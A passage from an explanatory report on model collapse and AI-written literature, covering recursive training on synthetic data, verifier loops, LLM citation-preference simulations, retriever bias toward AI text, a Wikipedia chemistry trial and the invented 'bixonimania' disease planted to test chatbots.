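Suppose the AI writer's articles overstate the effect of losing QRN1 by 10 percentage points. The model's estimate ends up 5 points too high if those articles make up half of the training data, and 0.1 points too high if they make up 1%. Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, by which they mean that larger training sets eventually stop helping. This is true in their model, but the remaining error can be too small to matter. In this example, a 1% share would not become the main source of error until the model had learned from about 2,500 batches.

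The formula is also too optimistic because an AI writer reads a literature that contains its own earlier articles, so each new article adds its overstatement to an estimate that is already too high. If the model averages all batches, as in the previous section's example, and a share α of every new batch consists of such articles, the estimate eventually settles too high by α/(1 − α) times the overstatement, even though random errors fade as real studies arrive. For an overstatement of 10 points, the estimate ends up 1.1 points too high when such articles make up a tenth of each new batch, 10 points when they make up half, and 30 points when they make up three quarters.

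Giving synthetic data less weight doesn't remove the error floor either. Dohmatob and colleagues showed that the best weight for synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows. To get the full benefit of more data, a developer would therefore have to identify and discard nearly all of the synthetic data.

Their experiments partly support the theory. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, adding synthetic data made improvement slow and then level off. In GPT-2-type language models trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text also slowed improvement, but the researchers only expected it to level off and did not observe this. They also compared models of 12, 18 and 24 layers trained on synthetic stories alone. The larger models did better with fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion.

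### Which of these results count as collapse

Gerstgrasser and colleagues say that accumulation avoids model collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues say that mixing real and synthetic data generally doesn't. Part of the disagreement is about the quality of the synthetic data, and part is about the word. The accumulation example, in which the typical error rises from 5 points to 6.4 and stays there, shows how much depends on the definition:

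- In their theoretical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues speak of collapse only if the error grows without limit, so the example does not qualify.
- Dohmatob and colleagues use the term when more data stop improving the model, so it does.
- Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. That model would have an error of 0.5 points after 100 generations, so the example qualifies clearly.

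Shumailov and colleagues' definition can't settle the question, because it concerns rare cases and overall resemblance, and the example has only a single number. Other researchers use "collapse" for output that shrinks to a few types, output that becomes uniform, or the growth of errors that earlier models introduced. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition. It also describes "knowledge collapse", a continuing narrowing of ideas that could affect society as well as models.

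Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, add that researchers often leave out how long collapse would take. They consider a model that learns the exact frequency of each outcome in its data, which is replaced with the model's own output in every generation. Such a model must eventually produce only one outcome. The expected number of generations this takes grows with the size of the dataset and the variety of the original data. If the original data contains two equally common wordings, collapse takes on average about 139 generations with 100 texts and 13,900 with 10,000 texts. Datasets for large language models are far bigger, so Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that, if this model is taken at face value, total collapse poses "virtually no present threat".

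This conclusion is convincing for total collapse but has little bearing on the loss of rare claims, as the position paper acknowledges. That loss matters more for an AI writer that covers little-studied genes, and a larger dataset doesn't prevent it.

### When checking the synthetic data helps

The results so far are for models trained on unchecked synthetic data. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analysed a loop with an ideal verifier. A model produces answers with added randomness, the verifier accepts those within a set distance of the truth, and the model retrains on the accepted answers.

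An example with one number shows the mechanism. Suppose that losing QRN1 really reduces scarring by 30%, but the model's estimate is 40%. Its answers scatter around 40 with a standard deviation of 10, and the verifier accepts those between 25 and 35. About 24% of the answers pass, and their average is 30.8. Retraining on them therefore reduces the error from 10 points to 0.8, although the verifier doesn't provide the right answer.

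If the answers scatter by only 2 points, fewer than 1% pass. Those that pass average 34.4, because nearly all of them lie at the upper edge of the accepted range. Some randomness in the output therefore helps by giving the verifier better answers to choose from, but Sheen and Zhou found that too much raises the error again.

Stricter checking doesn't always help either, because it leaves fewer answers to learn from. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, the error can fall and then rise as the standard tightens. But if training updates the whole model and the accepted range is narrow enough relative to the scatter, each round shrinks the original error by a roughly constant factor, whereas the same kind of loop without a verifier leads to collapse.

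All of this depends on an accurate verifier. Developers can come close to having one for code, which they can run, and for mathematics problems with known answers. For a claim about kidney scarring, the nearest equivalent is another experiment. Comparing a sentence with its source, as WikiCrow's graders did, doesn't establish that the claim is true. If a verifier uses an incorrect figure of 40% for the reduction, checking keeps the estimate at 40%. Selecting text by readers' preferences doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

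### When a model's output changes which data come next

In most of these studies, a model affects the content of its successor's training data but not which subjects the data cover. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines recursive training with performative prediction. If a model serves one group of users badly, they may stop using it, and less of the later training data will come from them.

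The researchers had no access to user data from a real service, so they simulated this response. One group's share of the data fell on a fixed schedule, regardless of how well the model actually served it. The work, which Wang and colleagues presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covered three tasks:

| Task | Favoured group | Disadvantaged group | Disadvantaged group's share | Generations |
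|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | Right-leaning articles | Left-leaning articles | 40% to 22% | 3 |
| Choosing between kinds of answer | Factual answers | Creative writing | 20% to 0% | 5 |
| Solving mathematics problems | School exam problems | Olympiad problems | 40% to 20% | 5 |

The experiments measured two kinds of bias. Preference bias is how far the output leans towards the favoured group, and disparate bias is the difference in accuracy between the groups.

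In the news task, the model continued the openings of 1,000 articles, half from each political side, and a classifier judged the political leaning of what it wrote. After training on real articles, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote right-leaning continuations 56% of the time. After three generations of training on synthetic text, the figure was 71% if each generation continued training from the last, and 65% if each started again from the base model. With real articles on the same schedule, the figures were 60% and 61%, respectively. Therefore, most of the rise came from the synthetic text rather than the shrinking share of left-leaning articles.

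In a test with Llama 2 7B, the simulated departure of users also added no visible bias. The right-leaning share reached 74.0% when the disadvantaged group's share fell, 74.6% when that group's share stayed constant and only the prompts were new, and 70.6% when the researchers reused the old prompts. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the increase in bias to the performative loop as a whole. Preference bias also rose in the task with factual and creative answers, but its size is hard to judge because the original scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6 and the researchers stretched them to a wider scale.

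Disparate bias fell in the mathematics task as the models became less accurate overall and the difference between easy and hard problems narrowed. An evaluation that measured only equality between the groups would have rated the worse model as fairer.

Accumulation slowed the rise in preference bias for most models without reversing it. Bias also rose when a second language model wrote half of the data, with the right-leaning share going from 62% to 72%. Changing the training method had more effect. Wang and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and chose the pairs by how coherent the text was. The right-leaning share then fell slightly, from 63% to 61%, and coherence improved. This was a preliminary test on one task, but it means that training a model on its own text does not always increase its bias.

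The most effective remedy for the news task was to generate several continuations and favour those that were coherent and resembled the real article's continuation. Like the verifier above, this adds information that the model did not produce.

### From training sets to a scientific literature

In the equations, a real data point is a new observation of the world. By that definition, a human-written review that only repeats earlier papers is closer to synthetic data, while a report of a new experiment can count as real data even if a language model wrote it. For claims about nature, the relevant quantity is therefore the share of new texts that rest on new measurements. Human authorship matters more for the variety of wording and ideas.

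Old papers remain in a literature, so it resembles the accumulation experiments more than the Gaussian example. But this protects an AI writer only if it reads them. If its search returned only a few papers on each question and favoured recent ones, it would learn each subject from the latest batch, as under replacement, even though the archive was complete. For a gene that nobody had studied before AI writers became common, there would be no older papers to read.

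A growing synthetic share can weaken the protection further. The limit of π²/6 holds only if each new batch is a smaller fraction of the whole than the one before. Suppose each generation of AI writers doubles the literature, and all the articles in a generation share the same random error because one model wrote them. Each new error then shifts the literature's average by half its size, however late it comes. In the QRN1 example, the typical error would reach about 25 points after 100 generations and keep growing. The literature couldn't keep doubling for long, but the calculation shows that keeping old papers is not enough if new text quickly outnumbers them.

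Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, studied programs that filter variables, keeping only those that seem most relevant to an outcome, before fitting a model. They used measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples and replaced the real outcomes with predictions from successive models. The genes picked by all three selection methods increasingly differed from those picked with the real outcomes. Models fitted to the selected genes then predicted worse, even when the real outcomes were restored, because the discarded genes were no longer available.

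An AI writer's search similarly ranks papers and discards most of them. If earlier AI articles influence the ranking, for example through citations, a relevant paper may drop out before the writer reads anything, and careful reading of the remaining papers can't recover it. Zhang and Chen found that accumulation can prevent such losses only if the combined data still rank the relevant variables above the others. More data make a ranking more precise but don't correct a wrong one.

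A literature may have several AI writers that learn from one another. Wu and colleagues represented such a group as a network with some stable sources, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. A model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does any model that keeps learning from it, even if it also learns from a stable source. The error stays under control if every model that supplies training data is connected, directly or indirectly, to a stable source. An AI encyclopedia that reads papers with new experiments would meet this condition on its own, but could lose this protection if it also read a rival that trains only on its own output.

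The directions of these effects carry over to a literature better than their sizes do. New measurements, old papers that the writer reads, and checks against the world reduce inherited error. A shared slant and a filter that depends on earlier output preserve it. The 1% loss per generation and the perplexities of OPT-125m have no direct equivalent in a literature, since nobody trains an AI writer on 100 texts or on its own output alone.

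None of these experiments shows collapse in a deployed model. Xie and Hu (2026) cite cases in regression, text generation and image synthesis in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, all from research settings. They also describe collapse as generally irreversible, which is true of a closed loop, but in the equations of Amin and colleagues the error falls again once real data are added.

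To show collapse in a deployed model, a developer would have to train a second version on the same amount of text without the synthetic part and compare the two. Successive commercial models differ in size, data and training methods, so improvement from one release to the next doesn't rule out a loss from synthetic text. A general test might not reveal the loss either. In the news experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share rose by 15 percentage points, while the score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by less than two. If a developer wanted to know whether an AI writer's successor had lost the less common findings about a gene, they would have to test it on those findings directly.

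## Simulations of a literature written by AI

An AI writer can fill a literature with its own texts even if nobody retrains it. Several research groups have simulated this by keeping the language models fixed while the collection of texts grows.

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write short papers about knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The models could cite from a pool of 120 real papers on the subject, published between 2015 and 2022, each with 50 to 500 citations. Each prompt listed 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and allowed at most ten citations. Half of the 120 prompts asked for a literature review and half for a position piece.

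The panels contained real titles and abstracts, but the researchers invented the authors' surnames, assigned the years at random, and hid the journals and citation counts, so a model couldn't see which papers were already famous. No search engine selected the papers it read. The researchers removed the references that the models invented, which averaged at most 1.2% per prompt.

In simulations that picked the same number of papers from the same panels at random, the most-cited tenth of papers received 15.6% of all citations instead of 10%, because some papers were picked more often by chance. When the eleven models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although every paper appeared in about 30 panels. A paper with a one-in-three chance of being picked each time would miss all 30 about five times in a million. None of the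 4,000 random simulations left more than one paper uncited.

This preference depends on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without the limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no different from chance. An AI encyclopedia can cite every paper on a gene that has only three, so it would show the preference mainly on well-studied genes, where it has to leave out most of the literature.

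### The models favour the same papers

Alemohammad and colleagues measured a model's preference for a paper as the share of the paper's appearances that led to a citation, minus the share expected if the model had no preference. After a correction for sampling noise, the average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.71, and models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company.

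Using several models therefore removes only part of the excess overlap between bibliographies. An equal mix of all eleven kept 72% of the average model's excess. The best mix kept 55%, but mostly by excluding the models that concentrated their citations most. The best single model kept 60%.

The preference follows the content of the abstracts. Papers on core methods did well and applied papers did badly. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the most favoured, and a paper on 3D object detection was among the least. When the researchers gave each title and abstract another paper's surname, year and places in the panels, GPT-5 mini's preference followed the text. It also persisted through four rewrites that changed the wording but kept the meaning. The invented surname and year still accounted for about 5% of the variation in this model's preferences, and most of that came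 from the surname.

The models may have learned from their training data which papers people cite, or they may share an idea of what a citable paper reads like. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for an AI writer because only a shared idea of how papers should read would apply to new papers, including the writer's own.

### The comparison with experts

Eight researchers who knew the field completed 53 of the same prompts. Their pooled choices gave the top tenth 18.9% of citations, compared with 18.7% expected by chance (a figure that rises when there are fewer prompts). On those prompts, the models' choices gave the top tenth between 24.5% and 31.9%. The experts only selected papers, while the models also wrote prose, but the gap remained when the models only selected papers.

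One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so this is close to a comparison between eleven models and one person. The experts' pooled choices were also inconsistent. When the researchers split the prompts into two halves, the experts' preferences in one half barely predicted those in the other, with a reliability of 0.03, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the models. A person with broad interests might produce this result, as might one who had stopped reading closely after seeing the same 120 abstracts about ten times each.

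Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that experts could have a shared preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's without it showing up in the data. They call this figure a sensitivity bound because they haven't established how reliable it is as a confidence limit.

### Adding the models' own papers

A longer experiment then used eight of the models. The 120 papers written in each round were added to the catalogue before the next round's random panels were drawn from it. No papers were removed, as in the accumulation experiments on training. The Claude models were left out because they couldn't keep to ten citations over many rounds.

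| | Round 0 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the catalogue | 120 | 1,440 |
| Real papers' share of the catalogue | 100% | 8.3% |
| Real papers in an average panel | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a model cites a real paper it sees | 33% | 63% |
| Citations of real papers per prompt | 9.87 | 1.53 |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

Most citations went to generated papers, but real papers' share of the citations was still nearly twice their share of the catalogue. The models cited an average of 63% of the real papers they saw, but they varied widely. One cited 92%, while another cited slightly fewer than an indifferent chooser would have. All the models cited generated papers at close to the indifferent chooser's rate, between 27% and 34%.

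This is partly reassuring for an AI writer that reads its own work. Most of the models favoured real papers even though no label distinguished them from generated ones. But the preference was too weak to offset the number of generated papers, which outnumbered real ones by eleven to one at the end.

Citations also remained concentrated, though by less than the raw figures suggest. When a catalogue grows and the number of citations does not, the top tenth of papers gets a larger share even if citations are chosen at random. By round 11, that share reached 29.1% with random choice, compared with 31.1% to 40.3% for the models. Among generated papers alone, the models' shares were still 1.7 to 11.2 percentage points above chance, so the concentration did not depend on a few real papers.

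### Why a real paper's chances rise as real papers become rare

A real paper's citation rate can rise even if the model's preference for real papers stays fixed. Suppose the model cites one paper from a panel of four, and is three times as likely to cite a given real paper as a given generated one. If all four are real, each has a 25% chance of being cited. If only one is real, its chance is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%, because the other three papers are generated and the model is less likely to cite them. The real papers' combined share of citations falls from 100% to 50%, which is still twice their share of the panel.

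Alemohammad and colleagues generalise this to panels of any size. Each paper j has a weight wⱼ, and the probability that a model cites a particular set C of k papers is

P(C) = (product of the weights in C) / (sum of such products over all sets of k papers in the panel)

Each real paper's weight is multiplied by a common factor b, which is 3 in the example. Under this formula, raising a rival's weight never improves a paper's chances. If b is above 1, replacing a generated rival with a real one tends to raise the rival's weight, so a real paper's average chance falls with every additional real rival. If b is 1, the number of real rivals does not affect this average.

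Competition may not be the only cause of the rise from 33% to 63%, because the generated papers also changed. In round 1, when half of the catalogue was real, the models cited real and generated papers about equally often. By round 11, they cited generated papers from the first generation on 39.6% of appearances, those from the second on 32.8%, and those from most later generations on about 28%. Part of the rise could therefore have happened because the generated papers got worse, rather than because there were fewer real papers.

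To isolate the effect of competition, the researchers compared panels within the same round, which by chance contained different numbers of real papers (two in one, for example, and seven in another). Using 7,557 appearances of real papers per model, they estimated how a real paper's chance of being cited depended on the number of other real papers in its panel. They compared each paper only with itself and each panel only with others from the same round, so neither a paper's quality nor a trend over time could explain the result.

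In all eight models, each additional real rival reduced the chance of citation, by between 0.31 and 3.07 percentage points. The two smallest effects were not statistically significant. They came from models that barely favoured real papers, for which the formula predicts small effects. Random choices from the same panels produced almost no effect. For the model with the largest effect, a straight-line calculation predicts that the loss of real rivals would raise the citation rate for real papers by about 35 points, but the final rate was 59 points above chance. The researchers attribute the difference to each lost rival having a larger effect when few remain.

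The test supports competition as a mechanism but does not explain why the models favoured real papers to begin with. The real papers may have been better.

The models agreed much less about which generated papers to cite than about which real ones. The correlation between their citation rates was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for generated ones, although each model had stable preferences among both. This would fit with the models having learned people's citation habits, which can't cover papers that did not yet exist. But the catalogue grew by only 120 papers a round, the output of a single model, so each of the eight models may have built up its own catalogue. If so, the 0.20 partly reflects differences between the papers.

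### What happens if search decides what the models see

Alemohammad and colleagues stress that citations in their simulation never changed what the models saw next. They also studied only one topic and did not examine which suggestions human authors keep or what journals publish. In a real literature, a search system fills the panel, and its ranking could strengthen or reverse the models' preferences.

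Suppose that at round 11 search were twice as likely to return a given generated paper as a given real one. An average panel would then contain 1.3 real papers. If models still cited 63% of those, real papers would get about 8% of all citations, the same as their share of the catalogue. A two-to-one search advantage for generated papers would therefore cancel the effect of the models' preference for real ones.

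Ranking by citations could have the opposite effect, because the newest generated papers would have no citations. Papers with more citations would also appear in more panels, so the models' preferences would compound from round to round, like the readers' preference for bold wording. PaperQA2 uses both text similarity and citation counts, so either effect is possible there.

### Do search systems rank AI text higher?

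Many search systems use a dense retriever, a neural network that turns a question and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the question's. Dai and colleagues found that these retrievers rank passages written by language models above human-written passages with the same meaning, and called this source bias.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect but noticed that all the retrievers in their replication had been trained on MS MARCO, a large set of questions paired with relevant passages. They therefore tested retrievers before and after this training, on collections containing each human passage and a Llama 2 rewrite of it. Before training, the retriever Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of questions about scientific claims and a relevant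 rewrite first for 22.7%. After training, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but in their results three of the eight combinations of retriever and collection shifted towards human text, because they had started with a stronger preference for AI text than they ended with. After training, seven of the eight combinations ranked AI text first more often than human text.

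Training on other data could have a larger effect. When Contriever was trained on human passages from a general question-answering collection, it ranked the human version first for 41.7% of questions and the AI version first for 14.6%. When it was trained on the AI rewrites instead, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. A search company that trains a retriever on recent web pages could therefore bias it toward AI text without meaning to.

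*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant favoured AI text on every collection, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The other eight gave mixed results, and one favoured human text on 13 of the 14 collections. The AI passages were often shorter than the human ones, but lengthening them did not reverse the preference of the first five retrievers.

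Huang and colleagues attribute the bias toward AI text to training data, in which passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable and use more specific words than other passages. AI text differs from human text in the same way, so a retriever that learns to give these features higher scores also gives AI text higher scores. Xion and Nejdl doubt that predictability is the main cause, because the passage that was more predictable to a retriever's own network got the higher score only about half the time. The two results are compatible, since Huang and colleagues found correlations of only 0.033 or less between predictability and scores. Predictability is probably one weak cue among several. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing predictability and word specificity in the training data, or by removing the part of a passage's numerical representation that corresponds to them.

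Other ranking methods may not share the problem. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that methods based on matching words do not consistently favor AI or human text. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a language model that judged relevance did not grade AI rewrites noticeably higher than the originals. PaperQA2 also uses a language model to judge relevance, but only for passages that the similarity ranking has already selected.

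### Ten rounds of searching and writing

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) combined search and writing in one loop. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets and started with a collection of human-written text. Five language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote answers that were added to the collection. In each later round, the models searched the enlarged collection before answering again. The researchers removed phrases from the answers that would have revealed that a language model wrote them.

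Once the collection included the first AI answers, BGE, a dense retriever, gave AI text 81% to 86% of the top five places, depending on the dataset. BM25, which matches words, gave it 20% to 58%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on average.

The simulation's design explains much of that last figure. It added five new texts per question in each of ten rounds, enough to fill the top 50. Each was also an answer to the exact question, unlike the human passages. AI text may therefore have ranked highly because it was relevant, a possibility Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An AI encyclopedia that writes a new article on the same gene every year would have a similar advantage, even if the retriever had no source bias.

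The first AI answers often improved the search. With BM25, the share of trivia questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82%. This measure then fell by about a fifth between the first and last rounds on the two datasets that Chen and colleagues report in most detail, but the models' own answers remained about as accurate.

Chen and colleagues traced this to a difference between the questions the models answered correctly and those they answered wrongly. For the first group, nearly all the top results eventually contained the correct answer. For the second, almost none did, because AI texts had pushed the correct human passages down the ranking. In later rounds, fewer than 1% of questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The loop preserved existing errors without adding many new ones, and a test of average accuracy would have missed the change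 in the search results. If an AI encyclopedia repeatedly called QRN1 a promising drug target, the mouse study that never mentions drugs could become hard to find, even if the encyclopedia's overall accuracy stayed the same.

*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), a study from the search company NAVER, tested search methods on pages written to mislead them. BM25, which ranks pages by matching words, let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models suppressed it better. Choosing BM25 to keep AI text from dominating the results could therefore let in more deliberately misleading text.

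### Graphite's simulation of AI search

Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reported in June 2026 on a simulation by Graphite, a firm that advises companies on visibility in AI search. Graphite asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as "What is the best restaurant in San Francisco?" and gave them real pages that commercial AI search systems had found to use as references. It then turned the models' answers into articles and supplied those as references in later rounds. The models became increasingly likely to give the same recommendations.

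Graphite benefits if companies believe that the pages an AI system reads strongly influence its answers. The work had not gone through peer review, and Axios adds that the work does not prove that real AI search is collapsing. OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios only that they keep improving their systems.

In the citation experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues gave every paper an equal chance of appearing, while in the simulation, Graphite supplied the AI-written articles itself. The simulation's results therefore indicate what could happen once such articles fill the references, but not how often search would select them. *RAG Collapse* (2026), which appears to be the full paper on the simulation, lists as future work some of the topics that matter most for an AI writer, including agents that run their own searches, models that read one another's articles, and possible remedies.

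Whether convergence is harmful also depends on the question. There is no single correct answer to which restaurant is best, so a narrower range of recommendations is a loss. If several models converged on the correct function of a gene, the result would be an improvement. An article that calls a gene promising is more like a restaurant recommendation than a statement of the gene's function.

Audits of real search systems give some idea of how often they return AI text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran an AI-text detector on the sources they cited. The detector classed about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026). This figure is rough because detectors make mistakes.

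*User First Intelligence* also describes an audit by Kakimov and colleagues of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. For questions in areas such as health and money, the summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for search rank. Most of the models in the citation experiment favored human-written text, but they were choosing among academic abstracts. AI-written web pages may compete better with ordinary web pages than generated papers do with published research. Both audits measure how much AI text reaches an answer, but not how much of that text came from the same system's earlier answers.

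## Field experiments with planted texts

Simulations do not show how often real scientists draw on a reference article, or how commercial chatbots treat a newly published page. Two research groups studied these questions by publishing texts of their own. One added accurate chemistry articles to Wikipedia and checked whether the wording of later papers became more similar to them. The other wrote about an eye disease it had invented and watched to see who would repeat the claims. People planned both experiments, but an AI writer's texts could spread by the same routes.

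### Chemistry articles on Wikipedia

For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley ran a randomised trial because simpler comparisons can't show whether Wikipedia articles influence scientific papers. A breakthrough may lead to both a new Wikipedia article and new papers, which would then share vocabulary even if no scientist had read the article. Citation counts can't settle the question either, since only about one paper in 10,000 cites Wikipedia.

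The researchers collected topics from textbooks and course lists at leading universities. Wikipedia already covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics in chemistry but only 47% of the master's-level ones, so they used the master's-level topics. PhD students wrote 43 short articles for $100 each, on subjects such as the synthesis of hydrastine. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded a random half and held back the rest. The test compares wording, so they needed the text of the unpublished articles too. Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted some of the uploads, sent others back as too technical and merged others into existing pages. Nobody had edited the unpublished half, so the researchers analyzed every article as the students first wrote it.

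The measure is cosine similarity, which treats a text as a list of word counts and ignores word order. For two lists v and w,

similarity = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

where v · w multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in v. Suppose that only two words matter. An article uses "kidney" three times and "scarring" four times, and a paper uses them four times and three times. The similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 96%. A paper that shares no words with the article scores zero. Thompson and Hanley also gave rare words more weight, so that "the" hardly counts.

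They compared each article with papers in 50 high-impact chemistry journals. One set of papers came out in the six months before the upload and the other between three and nine months after it. The average similarities were:

| Articles | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 11.240% | 11.164% | −0.077 points |
| Published | 11.104% | 11.145% | +0.041 points |

The vocabulary of chemistry keeps changing, and papers became less similar to the unpublished articles but slightly more similar to the published ones. The two changes differ by 0.118 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.036, giving a plausible range of about 0.05 to 0.19 percentage points.

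Thompson and Hanley concluded from simulations that a small change in similarity corresponds almost one for one to the share of meaningful words that changed. If so, a new Wikipedia article changed about one word in 830, or nearly five words in a chemistry paper of average length. The shift was larger among papers already close to an article's subject. Similarity rose by 0.18 points at the 75th percentile and by 0.08 at the 25th.

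### How large the effect can be

The full estimate is hard to accept given the number of readers. The published articles, or the pages that absorbed them, averaged 4,400 views a month, or about 40,000 each by the end of the measurement period. Each article had about 13,500 later papers to influence. Five changed words in each paper would total more than 60,000, so each view would have had to change more than one word, on average, in a paper that appeared within nine months. Most viewers can't have been chemists about to publish. Even the bottom of the plausible range requires about two changed words for every three views.

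Thompson and Hanley nevertheless extrapolated to all scientific publishers and estimated that each Wikipedia article changed 400,000 words across 85,000 papers. From this, they argued that Wikipedia spreads knowledge about 2,000 times as cheaply as ordinary research funding does. In the abstract of a later version, they claim changes to hundreds of related papers, which is much more plausible given the number of readers.

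A second wave of the trial raises another doubt. In November 2015 the researchers randomised 45 articles on econometrics, the statistical branch of economics. The articles drew only about 100 views a month. The average effect was 0.07 points with a standard error of 0.05, which could be chance, and Thompson and Hanley set this wave aside as too weak to be informative. But at the 25th percentile of similarity the estimate was 0.14 points, which was statistically significant and higher than the chemistry figure, even though hardly anyone had read the articles. The standard errors may therefore be too small. The chemistry analysis used 887,159 pairs of texts, but the pairs all come from the same 43 articles, and the usual corrections for such overlap work less well with so few articles.

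The direction of the chemistry result is more believable than its size. Random assignment rules out the breakthrough explanation, and the experiment is the most direct measurement in this report of how a reference article influences real papers.

### Which papers changed

Thompson and Hanley repeated the analysis for each part of a paper. The effect was 0.11 points in introductions, 0.11 in results sections and 0.09 in conclusions. It was 0.05 in methods sections and slightly negative in abstracts, but neither figure differed significantly from zero. The researchers think that chemists used the articles much like a review, to place their work in context. They don't conclude that Wikipedia has no effect on experiments, because most of the chemists had probably planned theirs before the upload. The gap between introductions and methods could also be due to chance.

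The article on the invented gene QRN1 changed the balance of evidence by affecting how researchers designed their studies and which results they published. The trial found no evidence of such an effect, though nine months was too short to find much. It did find an effect on introductions, where a borrowed phrase such as "a promising drug target" would usually appear.

The evidence on citations is weaker than either version's abstract suggests. In both abstracts, Thompson and Hanley claim causal evidence that papers gain citations when a Wikipedia article lists them as references, but in the body of the paper they call the evidence "suggestive, but not conclusive". The trial covered 107 such papers. Those listed in published articles received about 21% more citations than those in unpublished ones, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of two thirds. Page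 views predicted citations only at a lenient level of significance, and the relationship nearly vanished once the researchers controlled for each paper's earlier citations. Views were also not randomly assigned among the published articles, and a popular topic can attract both readers and citations.

The one clearly significant citation result was that the more citations a paper already had, the more it gained from page views. Taken at face value, the fitted equation implies that only papers with more than about four citations a month benefit. Thompson and Hanley see this as a sign that readers judge which findings are important. This pattern would also make citations more concentrated, as the language models' choices did in the simulations.

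The trial found no sign that free articles mattered most to scientists without journal subscriptions. When the researchers grouped papers by the income of the authors' country, the effect was 0.22 points in the richest group and 0.07 and 0.05 in the next two. The poorest group had only 381 papers, too few for a useful estimate. Scientists may need access to the underlying papers to benefit from a summary of them. The topics also came from courses at universities in rich countries and may have been less relevant elsewhere.

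### What the trial leaves out

The MIT CSAIL project page *Determining Wikipedia's Influence on Science* describes Wikipedia's possible influence on scientists as a "feedback loop". The trial tested only half of that loop, Wikipedia's effect on papers. Nobody checked whether the changed papers later affected Wikipedia, or whether writers of new articles drew on them.

For an AI writer, the largest gap is that similarity measures vocabulary and not claims, so a paper that refutes an article can resemble it as closely as one that copies it. The trial can't show whether scientists would repeat an unsupported sentence, and the PhD students presumably wrote few of those. Their texts also appeared on one of the world's most visited websites after volunteers had looked them over, while WikiCrow's articles had neither that audience nor that review. The econometrics articles may be the better comparison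 for a page on an obscure gene, since a text with 100 views a month has few chances to influence anyone.

All of this happened before people could ask a chatbot, so a chemist in 2015 had to open the Wikipedia page. A chatbot can now pass on a sentence from a page its user never sees.

### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students where language models get their training data. In an interview quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she said she wanted a clear case that would leave traces at every stage. She and her team made up "bixonimania", a condition in which blue light from screens makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. They published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work before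 peer review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| 26 April 2024 | The team posts the first preprint |
| April 2024 | Chatbots describe the disease as real |
| 6 May 2024 | The team posts the second preprint |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports on the experiment |
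| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the second preprint |

The team made the papers easy to recognize as fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The funders included the Galactic Triad, the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

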